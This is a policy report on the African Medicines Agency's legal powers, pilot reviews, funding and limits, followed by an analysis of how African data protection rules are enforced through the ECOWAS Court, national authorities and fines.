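
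### Organs and functions

The treaty creates four organs. *The Ratification of African Union Treaty* (Kenya National Assembly, 2023) reproduces the adopted text and the government's memoranda about it.

- The Conference of the States Parties takes the main decisions. It consists of the health ministers of the countries that have joined, and it must meet at least once every two years. It sets the members' contributions and adopts the budget.
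- The Governing Board supervises the agency between those meetings. Ismail and colleagues list nine members, of whom five are heads of national regulators, one from each of the African Union's regions. The others represent the regional economic communities, regional health organizations, national bioethics committees and the African Union Commission.
- The Secretariat, in Kigali, does the daily work under the Director General.
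- The Technical Committees consist of experts, largely from national regulators. They review product files and clinical trials, inspect factories and write the scientific opinions.

Heads of national regulators hold a majority on the agency's board, and their staff do much of its scientific work. The officials with the most reason to fear the agency therefore have considerable control over it.

Article 6 of the agency's treaty lists eighteen functions, most of which involve coordination. The agency organizes joint reviews of clinical trials, inspections and warnings about falsified products, and it connects laboratories. It can also take samples of medicines on sale in any member country and have them tested. If malaria tablets from a shop in Kampala contained too little active ingredient, the agency would send the test results to Uganda's regulator, which would decide whether to recall them.

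### Who decides on a medicine

An earlier version of the treaty, the African Union's *Draft Treaty for the Establishment of the African Medicines Agency* (2017), gave the agency more power. Its paragraph headed "Marketing authorization" made the agency responsible for "evaluation and decision-making" on selected products for priority diseases. The draft also referred to products that the agency "has authorized for marketing", and it let the agency make decisions about the safety of products for priority diseases.

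The text that the Assembly adopted in 2019 has none of those three provisions. It also changed the agency's main objective. The older design aimed to improve access to medicines, partly by having the agency oversee selected products itself, whereas the adopted text aims to strengthen the national and regional bodies that regulate medicines. The only remnant of the older design is in Article 6, which still allows the agency to "evaluate and decide on" selected products for priority diseases. A lawyer could read those words as a power to authorize the products.

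Under the continental assessment procedure published by the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization (AMRH) initiative, a positive recommendation does not imply approval, which remains up to national regulators. Public descriptions are often less precise. In March 2025, *New regional drug regulator approves five products* (Singira, 2025) reported the first recommendations as approvals. The Director General, Delese Mimi Darko, spoke to Adepoju of "continental approval of certain products", but also described the result as a scientific opinion or a recommendation.

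Whether a national regulator may act on such an opinion depends on its country's law. In 2016 the African Union adopted a model law on medical products that countries can use to update their statutes. According to Ismail and colleagues, a 2019 review found that only five countries had fully written it into national law and thirteen more were working on it. The same article reports that in mid-2025, 31 national regulators had legal provisions for delegating functions to the agency. But it also says that only some of the 31 countries that had ratified the treaty had passed such provisions, so the figure for regulators probably counts ratifications rather than changes in law.

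A country may still have much to do after ratification. Kenya's foreign ministry told parliament in 2022 that the country would have to amend laws and policies, possibly including the Pharmacy and Poisons Act, to match the model law.

Under Article 34, a state party can also withdraw on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for three years, a point it reached in November 2024. Two thirds of the parties could dissolve the agency if the Assembly agreed.

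### The continental listing pilot

Before the agency opened, AMRH tested how a continental review would work. Its pilot produced a public list of medicines that African experts had assessed and recommended, so that national regulators could authorize them without repeating the review. An application went through these steps:

1. AMRH invited manufacturers to propose products from a list of priorities. Medicines for noncommunicable diseases were one of the priority groups that AMRH chose.
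2. The company submitted its file through an electronic system hosted by South Africa's regulator. Staff had 15 days to check that the file was complete and another 15 to choose the experts.
3. Assessors from several countries reviewed the file in up to three rounds, with limits of 100, 60 and 30 days. Inspectors examined the factory at the same time.
4. A full meeting of the evaluation committee discussed the findings and made a recommendation.
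5. AMRH shared the reports with national regulators and listed the products that had passed.
6. Each country made its own decision.

The pilot's invitation to manufacturers went out on 1 November 2023. Eighteen manufacturers made 64 proposals, and AMRH chose 24 products, three of which it later removed for breaking the pilot's terms. By 31 October 2025, twelve of the remaining 21 had received a positive opinion and two a negative one. AMRH deferred the other seven to the next phase, under the African Medicines Agency. The pilot used 78 assessors and 72 inspectors, who carried out 17 factory visits, three remote inspections and four reviews on paper.

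Products took between 194 and 208 days to reach the list, within the 210-day target. Côte d'Ivoire then approved a product in two working days, Tanzania in 10, Ghana in 21 and Zambia in 28. Listing and national approval together took roughly 200 to 250 days, compared with about 490 for a ZaZiBoNa review and a national decision on schedule.

The gain looks smaller when compared with some of these countries' own review times. The continental route takes 208 to 222 days in Tanzania, where national reviews of generics averaged 202 days in 2020. It takes 233 to 247 days in Zambia, where national reviews averaged 214. The route would save far more time in Zimbabwe, where the average was 696 days, if its regulator acted on the recommendation as quickly as these four did.

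The 200-day figure also leaves out the start of the process. The press reported the first five listings in late March 2025, almost seventeen months after AMRH invited proposals. Some of that time went into choosing products and preparing files, which a permanent agency might do faster.

Other countries did not respond as intended. Some regulators registered products before the continental review had finished. Many others, according to Ismail and colleagues, did a full national review because they had not been told how to handle product samples, labels or later changes to a medicine. The four quick approvals therefore show what is possible, but there is no count of how many countries approved each of the twelve products. AUDA-NEPAD, which ran the pilot, helped fund the article and employs its lead author, and Darko is a co-author.

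The review had some avoidable delays. Files sometimes waited weeks for the next committee meeting, and a few needed translation from French. More frequent meetings would prevent much of this delay, but they would take assessors away from their national work.

The pilot was also easier than the agency's own work will be. According to Ismail and colleagues, the files were for generics, whose makers mainly have to show that a product matches an existing one. The agency intends to concentrate on vaccines and complex products, for which reviewers must judge new evidence of safety and effect. Egypt was the only African country among the seven where factories were inspected, so the pilot showed little about whether a continental review helps African manufacturers.

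### The agency's first year

The agency began work in October 2025, according to GNA's *African Medicines Agency begins full operations* (2025), but it spent most of its first year taking over earlier programmes and setting up its own. The European Medicines Agency's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)* dates the formal handover of AMRH and a continental drug safety programme to January 2026. The African Medicines Agency and WHO signed a cooperation agreement alongside the 2026 World Health Assembly, according to allAfrica.

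According to Darko, the agency wants products that few countries have the experts to review, such as a new vaccine or a tool against malaria or tuberculosis, because it adds the most value there. Darko told Adepoju that it might add no value for an antibiotic or paracetamol, since most regulators can review those.

The table separates what the agency had done by the end of October 2026 from what it still plans to do.

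| Area | Done | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | Took over AMRH's work, including seven deferred applications | Central reviews of vaccines, complex products and products of public health importance |
| Scientific committees | Inaugurated seven on 26 October 2026 | Regular opinions on products, trials, inspections and safety |
| Training | Opened a hub for regulators on 27 October 2026 | Courses, mentoring and placements to fill skills gaps |
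| Advice to manufacturers | Opened a second hub on the same day | Advice early in a product's development |
| Standing | 34 member states | Membership of all 55 states, recognition by WHO as a listed authority and financial independence by 2030 |

The committee date comes from allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026) and the membership figure from allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026) describes the hubs.

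The committees matter most because they do the scientific work. They cover medicines and vaccines, clinical trials, market control, laboratories, safety monitoring, inspections, and medical devices. If the new committees began reviewing an application in late October 2026 and met the pilot's 210-day target, the product would reach the list in late May 2027. Until then, AMRH's pilot will be the strongest evidence about the agency's reviews.

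### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

The outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the species that cause Ebola disease, gave the agency a more urgent task. Teams from WHO and the Congolese health ministry were working in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. No regulator had authorized a vaccine or treatment for this species, so doctors could use candidate products only in trials or under emergency rules.

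The agency joined discussions with EMA's emergency task force, African regulators and the African Vaccines Regulatory Forum, a WHO network that reviews trials. The discussions covered candidate vaccines, treatments and drugs for people who had been exposed to the virus. EMA dates the first of them to June 2026. Researchers were planning trials of two antivirals and, later, a vaccine candidate.

Talks of this kind can save time because a trial has to produce the evidence that regulators will need. If researchers measure the amount of virus in patients' blood but regulators want to know how many patients survived, the trial may not support an authorization. Agreeing early on what to measure avoids this, and one discussion with several regulators is quicker than a separate discussion with each.

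The agency coordinated and advised here. The accounts, which come from the two agencies and from Darko, do not mention a trial that the discussions changed or brought forward. But the work shows that the agency could take part in an emergency eight months after it opened, before it had committees of its own.

### WHO maturity levels

WHO assigns its maturity levels with the Global Benchmarking Tool, a detailed checklist covering areas such as authorization, inspections, laboratory testing, clinical trials and safety monitoring. At level 1, a country has only some elements of a regulatory system. At level 2, the regulator performs part of its essential work. At level 3, the system is stable, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving. A serious weakness in one area can keep the overall rating low.

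The number of African regulators at level 3 was still ten in October 2026, WHO's Director-General said at the agency's conference in Kigali (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026). The ten are the regulators of Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. No African regulator has been reported at level 4.

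None of the ten is in central Africa, the region of the 2026 Ebola outbreak. At least seven are in countries that have joined the treaty. South Africa is not a party, even though its regulator hosted the electronic system that the pilot depended on.

The rating describes a whole system, which can be much weaker than the individual experts who work in it. In early 2023, Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board told members of parliament that the country was at level 1, mainly because its laws did not fit together. Yet two of the board's officers chaired continental committees at the time, one for medicines and one for medical devices. Kenya also had the largest pharmaceutical industry in its trading bloc, with more than 30 plants.

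Staff numbers differ just as widely. The Kenyan board said it had fewer than 15 people working on regulation and needed about 100. The minutes give no job titles, and the figure may cover only technical reviewers. Having more assessors does not guarantee a higher rating. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had almost four times as many assessors as Zimbabwe in 2021, but only Zimbabwe has since reached level 3.

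### Strong and weak regulators

The agency plans to build on the strongest regulators. Those at level 3 signed a cooperation agreement in Cairo in February 2025, before the agency opened (Africa CDC, *Landmark agreement among Africa's leading National Medicines Regulatory Authorities to foster collaboration*, 2025). Darko calls them the "initial backbone" of the agency's work and expects them to act first on its recommendations. The agency will also use experts from regulators that WHO has not fully assessed, which makes sense given cases like Kenya's.

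A weak national regulator could gain a great deal from the agency. If the agency assesses a new vaccine, a country with no vaccine specialists receives a report that it could not have written. The country can also ask for help with laboratory tests, and its staff can attend training or work alongside more experienced colleagues. Its regulator then only has to check that the imported vaccine is the one the agency reviewed, that it stays safe in use, and that nobody is selling a fake version.

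But the country's staff may get little practice in assessing products. Ismail and colleagues say regulators with higher ratings are more likely to lead reviews and inspections, while those with lower ratings often take part as observers or rely on the results. They warn this could widen the gap between countries. A regulator that always relies on others also finds it harder to notice mistakes in their work.

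Participation also takes money and staff, because national regulators have to second experts to joint sessions. Poorer countries have received help with travel and daily expenses. The agency planned to recruit 43 staff in its first phase and another 150 between 2026 and 2030. Many of the best candidates already work for national regulators, and a small office that loses one of its few reviewers to the agency in Kigali may not be able to replace them for years.

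Several African regulators depend on fees for nearly all their income. If companies expect to pay less when a country relies on the agency's review, the regulator has a financial reason to do the whole review itself. A separate fee for using the agency's reports could solve this, but Ismail and colleagues note that countries have no common model for such a fee.

### Who pays for the agency

The Conference of the States Parties sets an annual contribution for each member and can penalize those that do not pay. Each member also owes the $100,000 seed contribution, which would have given the agency $3.4 million if all 34 had paid by October 2026.

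The African Union Commission planned to spend $7.57 million on African Medicines Agency staff over eight months of 2025, including recruitment, allowances, training and medical costs. At the same rate, a full year would cost about $11.4 million, though some of the recruitment costs would not recur. Neither figure includes inspections, computer systems or reviews of medicines.

Donors have filled part of the funding gap. The European Commission awarded €10 million in May 2023 to help establish the agency. EMA paid for the assessment of ten products in the listing pilot. Gold, a consultant to the Gates Foundation, names it among the pilot's main funders in *Around the Globe*.

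Kenya's foreign ministry told parliament that donors would support the agency at the start and member states would pay once that support ended. At a hearing in February 2023, the Pharmaceutical Society of Kenya asked what would happen when the donors pulled out. The agency plans to become self-reliant by 2030, partly by charging companies for reviews, inspections and advice.

Fees alone are unlikely to cover the agency's costs. At the $12,000 that WAHO charged its highest-paying applicants in 2023, the agency would need about 950 applications a year to cover $11.4 million in staff costs, and the pilot handled 21 in two years. The agency could charge much more to review a vaccine for 34 countries, but only if companies expected those countries to follow its opinion.

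According to Adepoju, by July 2026 the agency had not published a detailed breakdown of its budget, staffing or long-term sources of income, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its work depends on Europe and the Gates Foundation, or how many members have paid. The treaty commits the agency to international standards of transparency, which gives members a basis for requesting this information.

### Duplication and national authority

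One criticism is that Africa already has enough ways to share reviews. The maker of a malaria medicine can apply for WHO prequalification, which many regulators rely on, or use the regional procedure in West Africa. It can also apply to Switzerland's regulator, which reviews some products together with African authorities. A continental opinion would add another option, but the company would still need national authorizations.

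Darko replied that those schemes lead African regulators to rely on work done elsewhere, while in the agency they do the work themselves and build their skills. Darko added that many of the people who review products for WHO are African, so the continent's problem is coordination. The agency also wants to advise companies earlier, before a badly designed trial causes a delay.

The duplication with WHO prequalification varies by product. Prequalification covers a limited range, which Kenya's regulator summarized for parliament as malaria, HIV, reproductive health, childhood diarrhoea and emergencies such as Covid-19. A complex cancer medicine would usually fall outside that range. Malaria products and vaccines do overlap, and the agency has named both among its priorities. Its new five-year plan with WHO would be the obvious place to divide that work.

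Others share the national regulators' fear of losing power to the agency. Before the treaty existed, Angama-Anyetei, an African Union official, tried to calm this fear by promising in Health Policy Watch's *African Health Ministers Green Light Treaty for Establishment Of African Medicines Agency* that the agency would be lean and would not override national sovereignty. Darko gives the same assurance today and adds that the agency is only as strong as the national regulators. The adopted treaty largely supports their assurance, apart from the stray words "evaluate and decide".

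The African Medicines Agency is criticized both for threatening national authority and for duplicating other reviews. Its opinions don't bind countries, so they don't threaten national authority, but this is also the main reason they duplicate other reviews. Making them binding would reduce the duplication but strengthen the objection about national authority, so the agency has to persuade regulators to follow its opinions voluntarily.

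Even if every regulator accepted an opinion on a medicine, trade restrictions would still limit its sale in some countries. Kenya's drug manufacturers supported the treaty but asked parliament how they could sell in Algeria and Morocco, which favour locally made products, and in Ghana, which bars imports of certain medicines.

### Comparison with the European Medicines Agency

EMA doesn't authorize medicines either. Its committee, whose members come from national regulators, has up to 210 days to give a scientific opinion, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. AMRH studied this procedure when it designed its own, and its pilot also had an overall target of 210 days.

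The next step differs. In Europe, the European Commission turns the opinion into a single authorization that holds across the EU. Under legislation the member states accepted, national regulators must recognize that authorization, although each government still decides whether its health service will pay for the medicine. An African regulator may follow the opinion it receives, ignore it or start the review again.

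The African Union Commission has no comparable power. Two thirds of the parties could amend the treaty to create one, but under Article 36 the amendment would take effect only after fifteen states had ratified it. Many parliaments would still have to change their medicines acts.

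## Enforcement against states and companies

The African Medicines Agency has no power over a national regulator that ignores its opinions. Data protection rules have a similar weakness. A government may promise a law and never pass it, and a company may break a law that exists. Few bodies can act against a government that breaks its promise, and those that can seldom change what it does. National authorities have been far more active against companies, including in countries that have never joined the Malabo Convention.

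### Monitoring and disputes under the treaties

Article 32 of the Malabo Convention requires the chairperson of the African Union Commission to report to the Assembly on a monitoring mechanism. The mechanism must regularly report to the Executive Council on each party's progress. Most of its other tasks concern cybercrime, such as studying how offenders behave and advising governments on security. Its strongest measure is a critical report to the Council, whose members include the foreign ministers of the states criticized.

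Under Article 34, if one party believes another has broken the convention, the two governments should negotiate and, if that fails, try mediation, conciliation or another peaceful method that both accept. If a party never created a data protection authority and a leak there exposed the records of people in a neighbouring country, the neighbour's government could complain through diplomats. The first government could decline mediation, however, and the people affected would have no procedure of their own. A party can also leave the convention on a year's notice.

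Orji (2018), in *The African Union Convention on Cybersecurity*, blamed the convention's weak effect partly on the lack of effective regional coordination and argued for a monitoring mechanism within the African Union. The convention already provided for one but did not enter into force until 2023. Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, noted that Africa still had no counterpart to the European Data Protection Board, through which the European Union's national data protection authorities coordinate their decisions.

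A working draft of the medicines treaty, the African Union's *Legal Framework for African Medicines Agency*, had a stronger procedure. Disputes went first to the Conference of the Parties. If the Conference reached no decision, or one side rejected its decision, either side could request arbitration by three people, whose ruling would bind both. If one side had not named an arbitrator after three months, the other could ask the Conference's chairperson to do so, which kept a government from blocking the process by refusing.

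The draft shows only what was under consideration, and the Assembly removed several strong provisions from other drafts before it adopted the treaty. Binding arbitration would also have settled few of the problems that matter to companies, because a regulator that ignores the agency's opinion breaks no rule, which leaves nothing to arbitrate. Under the draft, a company could appeal to the agency's board against a scientific opinion it disagreed with, but it had no remedy if a national regulator ignored a favourable one.

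### The ECOWAS Court and Nigeria's data law

The ECOWAS Community Court of Justice hears cases from individuals as well as governments. By 2021 the bloc's data protection act had bound Nigeria for eleven years, but Nigeria still had no general data protection statute. In *The Sweet and Sour Parts of the ECOWAS Court's Decision*, Babalola, a Nigerian lawyer, describes asking the Court in July 2021 to order the government to enact one.

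The government answered that it had already complied. It listed twelve instruments, including the constitution, a law on national identity numbers, a law on child rights and the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation of 2019. Only the regulation dealt with personal data in general, and parliament had not passed it.

The Court ruled for Nigeria on 13 March 2023. It reasoned that the ECOWAS act requires a legal framework, which need not be a single statute or even an act of parliament. The Court looked at the substance of the framework, meaning whom it protects, how the state applies it and what remedies people have. It thought several of the government's laws were too narrow, and some were older than the ECOWAS act. But it accepted the 2019 regulation, with its implementation rules, as a framework. The regulation went further than the ECOWAS act in requiring organizations to appoint data protection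 officers.

The judges admitted that Nigeria had not domesticated the act through a statute or a new authority "as ordinarily desired", but found that the existing rules met the act's aim "unless the contrary is proven". They also praised the government's creation of a data protection bureau in February 2022 and its bill that October, both after the suit began.

This ruling makes compliance easier for governments, because a ministry or agency can issue a regulation much faster than parliament can pass a law, and in the Court's view that may be enough. But a regulation can be withdrawn just as fast, and it ranks below any statute that conflicts with it. Babalola made this point about ranking in Nigeria, where the narrower laws on health or telephones outrank the general regulation. The Court also treated the delay in setting up an authority as only a shortcoming, although Article 14 of the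 act requires one. A missing statute would therefore not be enough for a future claimant, who would need evidence that protection fails in practice, such as complaints that nobody investigated.

Babalola, who lost the case, feared the decision would make the government complacent. Parliament still passed a data protection act later that year. The suit may have helped by giving the government a reason to show progress, but Nigeria also had commercial reasons to legislate.

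In January 2023, before the ECOWAS ruling, Babalola had started a second case to test whether Nigerian judges could apply the act directly. The National Industrial Court of Nigeria's *Olumide Babalola L.P v Attorney General of the Federation* (2024) records the government's answer that a treaty has no force of law until Nigeria domesticates it. The two positions are legally compatible, because a state can owe its neighbours a duty that its own courts do not apply. Together, however, they meant that a Nigerian employee whose employer misused personal data could not rely on the act, even though the state had fulfilled it.

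The judge found that the constitution lets this particular court apply ratified treaties on labour without a statute. The judge declined to rule on whether the ECOWAS act is such a treaty, calling the question academic because the claimants had brought no actual dispute between an employer and a worker. The question was therefore still undecided in the bloc's largest member fourteen years after the heads of state made their acts on data "directly applicable".

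### Judgments that states ignore

If Babalola had won in the ECOWAS Court, Nigeria might not have complied with the judgment. The Court relies on member states to enforce its judgments under their own rules of civil procedure, and each state is supposed to name an authority to receive them. TheNigeriaLawyer reported that when Justice Dupe Atoki, then a judge of the Court, reviewed the system, only six states had named an authority and the enforcement rate was 34%.

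Later figures are lower. In October 2025 the Court's president, Ricardo Cláudio Monteiro Gonçalves, said states had enforced about 30% of judgments (APAnews, *ECOWAS Court urges member states to enforce court's judgments*). In February 2026 he told Nigeria's chief justice that 80% could not be enforced (Nnochiri, *Nigeria, others ignore our judgment, ECOWAS Court laments*). Enforcement is unlikely to have fallen from 30% to 20% in four months, so the Court probably counted differently each time.

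The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *ECOWAS Court, stakeholders meet over unenforced judgments* reports 128 cases against Nigeria since 2001, of which 66 were closed, 10 executed and 52 still awaiting execution. If the closed cases left no judgment to execute, Nigeria had executed 10 of 62 judgments, or 16%.

Atoki argued that disobedience is a worldwide problem and cited the European Court of Justice, which in 2004 had 144 cases of member states failing to meet their obligations. The comparison is weak because those cases concern breaches of European law in general, and many of the states may have obeyed once they lost.

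The ECOWAS Court has tried to improve enforcement mostly through meetings and reporting. Its *Compliance with the Court's decisions* announced the first meeting of officials from the national enforcement authorities, held in Lagos on 23 and 24 June 2025. The officials recommended named contacts in each country, annual reports on the status of each judgment and a common guideline on compensation, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *ECOWAS court to bolster judgment enforcement, proposes unified reparation guideline*.

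The Court now also sets deadlines in its judgments, asks the parties to report back and presents the results to the heads of state. Its president conceded in a speech at a bilateral meeting that these steps may not be enough (Nigerian Bar Association, *ECOWAS Court President Ricardo Claudio Monteiro Goncalves Delivers Address at Bilateral Meeting*, 2026). At a second meeting, in Cotonou in June 2026, the president still called enforcement one of the most pressing problems of the regional court system (Dankwah, *ECOWAS Court seeks stronger compliance with judgments*, 2026).

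ECOWAS has a stronger tool in a 2012 supplementary act, which allows sanctions against members that fail to meet their obligations. Atoki wanted to use it against states that disregard judgments, but said that the Court's protocols first needed a procedure for doing so. Atoki also said that citizens and campaign groups could use Article 15 of the act to press governments to write regional texts into national law. Groups in Liberia or Sierra Leone, neither of which had a data protection law in 2024, might try this.

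Political leaders have not followed the 2012 act consistently, even in the cases it covers most clearly. Article 12 bars coup leaders from running for president and bars ECOWAS from recognizing them if they take power that way. Yet ECOWAS lifted all its sanctions on Guinea after the military ruler stood for election and won. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can the incoming ECOWAS Commission reclaim regional relevance?* (2026) calls this a violation of the act. If heads of state will not enforce their rule on coups, they are unlikely to punish a neighbour for failing to pass a privacy law.

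### Three states leave ECOWAS

A binding rule also stops applying to a state that leaves the organization that made it. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their departure soon after the ECOWAS summit of December 2023, and it took effect in January 2025. The dispute was over coups, sanctions and security, not personal data, but leaving ECOWAS also took the three countries out of its data act.

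The data protection statutes of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger stay in force after the three countries leave ECOWAS, so a bank in Niamey has the same duties as before. Their governments, however, have no duty to adopt the revised ECOWAS act of 2026, and nobody could bring a case like Babalola's over what they do after leaving. Niger still has a treaty commitment on data because it deposited its ratification of the Malabo Convention in 2022. Burkina Faso and Mali had not signed the convention by July 2024, according to the African Union's list.

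The departures may also have made ECOWAS more cautious towards its remaining members. When soldiers seized power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, ECOWAS rejected their timetable for returning to civilian rule and threatened sanctions. The soldiers kept their timetable, and at the July 2026 summit the heads of state made no further threat. The Institute for Security Studies attributes this softer response to the withdrawals. It also reports that a revision of the bloc's democracy rules stalled because members objected to presidential term limits and to the enforcement mechanisms. ECOWAS may have had other reasons for softening its response, but having just lost a fifth of its members, it has an obvious motive to avoid losing more.

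An act that binds countries through their membership does not have to wait for ratifications, but a dispute over an unrelated subject can end a country's membership, so that the rules no longer bind it.

### Powers in twenty national laws

Companies answer mainly to national authorities. To find out what those authorities may do, Raji and colleagues examined the data protection laws of 20 African countries that were available in English in March 2024. Three researchers independently checked each law for certain provisions.

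| Provision | Laws out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A data protection authority | 20 | 100% |
| Registration or notification by organizations that handle data | 20 | 100% |
| Financial penalties, from the authority or a court | 20 | 100% |
| Criminal penalties | 20 | 100% |
| Application to government as well as business | 20 | 100% |
| Administrative sanctions, such as orders to stop | 17 | 85% |
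| Victims' right to sue for compensation | 13 | 65% |
| Application to organizations abroad | 11 | 55% |
| Compliance audits | 10 | 50% |

The researchers often disagreed at first, scoring 0.35 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The score rose to 0.77 after they discussed their differences and decided to count only explicit provisions. Because the second score partly reflects that discussion, it is weaker evidence that other readers would reach the same answers. Lesotho, Uganda and Zimbabwe, the countries missing from the 85%, were unclear cases. Zimbabwe's authority, for instance, has to ask a court to act.

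The sample also leaves out 18 of the 38 countries that had a law at the time, because no English version was available. Most French-speaking countries are among them, including Senegal and Burkina Faso, which have some of the oldest authorities on the continent. The percentages cover only the remaining 20 laws and may not hold for the continent as a whole.

Similar powers can lead to very different penalties. Kenya's law sets the maximum administrative fine at 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or 1% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. The European Union's GDPR sets it, for the most serious breaches, at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With *T* for turnover, the two ceilings are

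Kenya: the smaller of 5 million shillings and 0.01 × *T*

European Union: the larger of €20 million and 0.04 × *T*

In Kenya, a shop chain with a turnover of 200 million shillings can be fined up to 2 million, and a telephone company with a turnover of 100 billion can be fined up to 5 million, or 0.005% of turnover. These limits protect small firms from ruin but give large ones little to fear from a single fine. Somalia allows penalties of up to $1 million, while Malawi's limit is 20 million kwacha, a small sum for a foreign company.

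A fine also goes to the state, so the person whose data leaked may receive nothing. In 13 of the 20 countries, that person can sue. Raji and colleagues found no right to sue in the laws of Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, and could not determine whether one exists in Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. In Malawi, Nigeria and Somalia, the authority can order the company to pay compensation or give up its profits from the breach.

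Individuals can face criminal penalties. Rwanda's law provides for one to three years in prison for sharing personal data illegally. In Lesotho and Eswatini, if a court imposes a prison sentence on a company, its chief executive has to serve it.

### Fines, orders and a prison sentence

Africa's largest data protection penalty by far is the $220 million that Nigeria imposed on Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, in July 2024. Most others have been below $1 million, according to Raji and colleagues. *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (Raji, 2026) cites the Meta penalty as a sign that enforcement of the continent's data protection laws has begun. But Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission imposed it for breaches of consumer as well as data rules. Meta appealed, and a Nigerian tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025.

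WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports that Nigeria's data protection authority settled a separate case against Meta on terms that have drawn some criticism. The authority also fined MultiChoice, a pay television company, $500,000 for privacy violations that it called "patently intrusive". The consumer agency's penalty on Meta was 440 times as large. A country's strongest tool against a technology company may therefore lie outside its data protection law, with an agency that no data treaty mentions.

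The table gives examples from eight countries, with their position on the Malabo Convention in July 2024.

| Country | Action | Malabo Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Meta, $220 million (consumer agency, 2024); MultiChoice, $500,000 (data authority) | Signed, not ratified |
| Kenya | Oppo, a phone maker, 5 million shillings (2022); two digital lenders, $20,000 (2023) | Not signed |
| Uganda | Prison for a director of a digital lender (2025) | Not signed |
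| South Africa | Infringement notice to the justice department (2023) | Signed, not ratified |
| Eswatini | Motor vehicle accident fund, 150,000 emalangeni, about $8,000 (2023) | Not signed |
| Tanzania | High Court penalty for using a newborn's photo on Instagram without the mother's consent | Not signed |
| Angola | Africell, a telephone company, $150,000 (2023) | Party |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Formal warning and order to deactivate the Yango transport app (2023) | Party |

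Two of the eight countries (25%) were parties to the convention, compared with 16 of the African Union's 55 members (29%), so joining it seems to make little difference to whether a country takes action. The list is too short to prove this, and it over-represents countries whose cases appear in the English-language press. But the result makes sense, because an authority gets its powers from national law and can fine a company whether or not its government has ratified a treaty.

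Kenya is the best example of a country that enforces without being a party. Its data protection authority issued over 110 decisions in 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026). In early 2026 it fined a hospital for processing personal data unlawfully and a school for publishing a child's examination results in a national newspaper without the parents' consent. It also confirmed that Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, had deleted the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans, after a court found the collection unconstitutional. Losing such data may hurt a company that depends on it far more than a fine would. The courts have also ruled that the authority can decide complaints and impose fines but can't rule on breaches of the constitution.

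Oppo received the highest fixed fine that Kenya's law allows, 5 million shillings, for failing to comply with the authority's earlier orders. A large manufacturer could treat that sum as a cost of doing business.

In July 2025 a Ugandan court convicted and imprisoned a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent, the country's first criminal conviction for a data offence. A wealthy lender can pay a fine out of revenue, but a director has to serve a prison sentence personally. All 20 laws in the study allow criminal penalties, so other countries could do the same if prosecutors took up the cases.

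Data protection authorities have also acted against public bodies, even though governments appoint the authorities' leaders. Eswatini's fine went to a state accident fund, and South Africa's notice went to a government department. But investigations can be slow. South Africa's regulator took about two years to issue an enforcement notice to TransUnion, a credit bureau that had reported a security breach in March 2022.

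These examples come mainly from Raji and colleagues and from WeeTracker, which relies on a report by Yellow Card, a payments company. Both describe the penalties that authorities announced, which can differ from what companies paid.

### Medicines regulators as gatekeepers

A medicines regulator can withhold marketing authorization if a company fails to prove that its product is safe, effective and well made. The regulator can therefore block the product before it is sold, without having to discover a breach, calculate a fine or collect money from a firm abroad.

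A fine on Meta leaves Nigerians free to use WhatsApp, but refusing to approve the only available treatment for a disease leaves patients without it. A regulator under pressure from a health ministry may find it hard to refuse.

Data protection laws use part of this method. All 20 laws in the study require organizations to register with the authority or notify it, and Tanzania's minister ordered organizations there to register by 8 April 2026, with audits to follow. But registration mostly gives the authority a record of who holds personal data. Some of these laws also require the authority's prior approval, but only for certain sensitive uses. Côte d'Ivoire's order against Yango was more like a refusal to approve a medicine, although it came after the service was already running and had drawn complaints. The regulator suspected that the app was recording conversations in vehicles without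 telling the people inside.

Authorization rules control only the companies that apply for authorization, and people who sell falsified malaria tablets do not apply. The African Union's 2017 draft of the medicines treaty begins by acknowledging that weak regulatory systems have let substandard and falsified products circulate in many member states. Catching these products requires border checks, laboratory tests on samples from shops, and police and prosecutors who will take the case.

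These remain national tasks, because the African Medicines Agency can only pass on its test results. Authorized medicines can also be substandard. A factory may make good tablets for its first inspection and worse ones three years later, and a regulator with a handful of technical staff may not reinspect it soon enough to notice.

Weak inspection also distorts the record, since a refused application leaves a file, while a falsified tablet that nobody tests leaves no trace.

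### Cooperation among data protection authorities

Data protection authorities have their own association, the African Network of Personal Data Protection Authorities. At the network's May 2026 conference in Abidjan, which also produced a declaration, authorities from 24 countries agreed on a roadmap to 2030. By then 39 authorities were fully operational, according to WeeTracker, so many were absent.

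According to APAnews (2026), the declaration describes a persistent lack of money, independence, technical capacity and working tools at the data protection authorities, and warns that uncoordinated national laws weaken the protection of citizens. It calls on heads of state, prime ministers and finance ministers to take responsibility for data protection, presumably because they control public budgets.

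The declaration calls on companies and public bodies to move from "symbolic compliance to demonstrable compliance". An organization would have to keep an up-to-date register of its data processing, assess the risks and appoint a trained data protection officer. Posting a privacy policy on its website would no longer be enough. A declaration by regulators cannot create legal requirements, although APAnews describes these measures that way. They bind a company only where national law already contains them or a parliament adds them.

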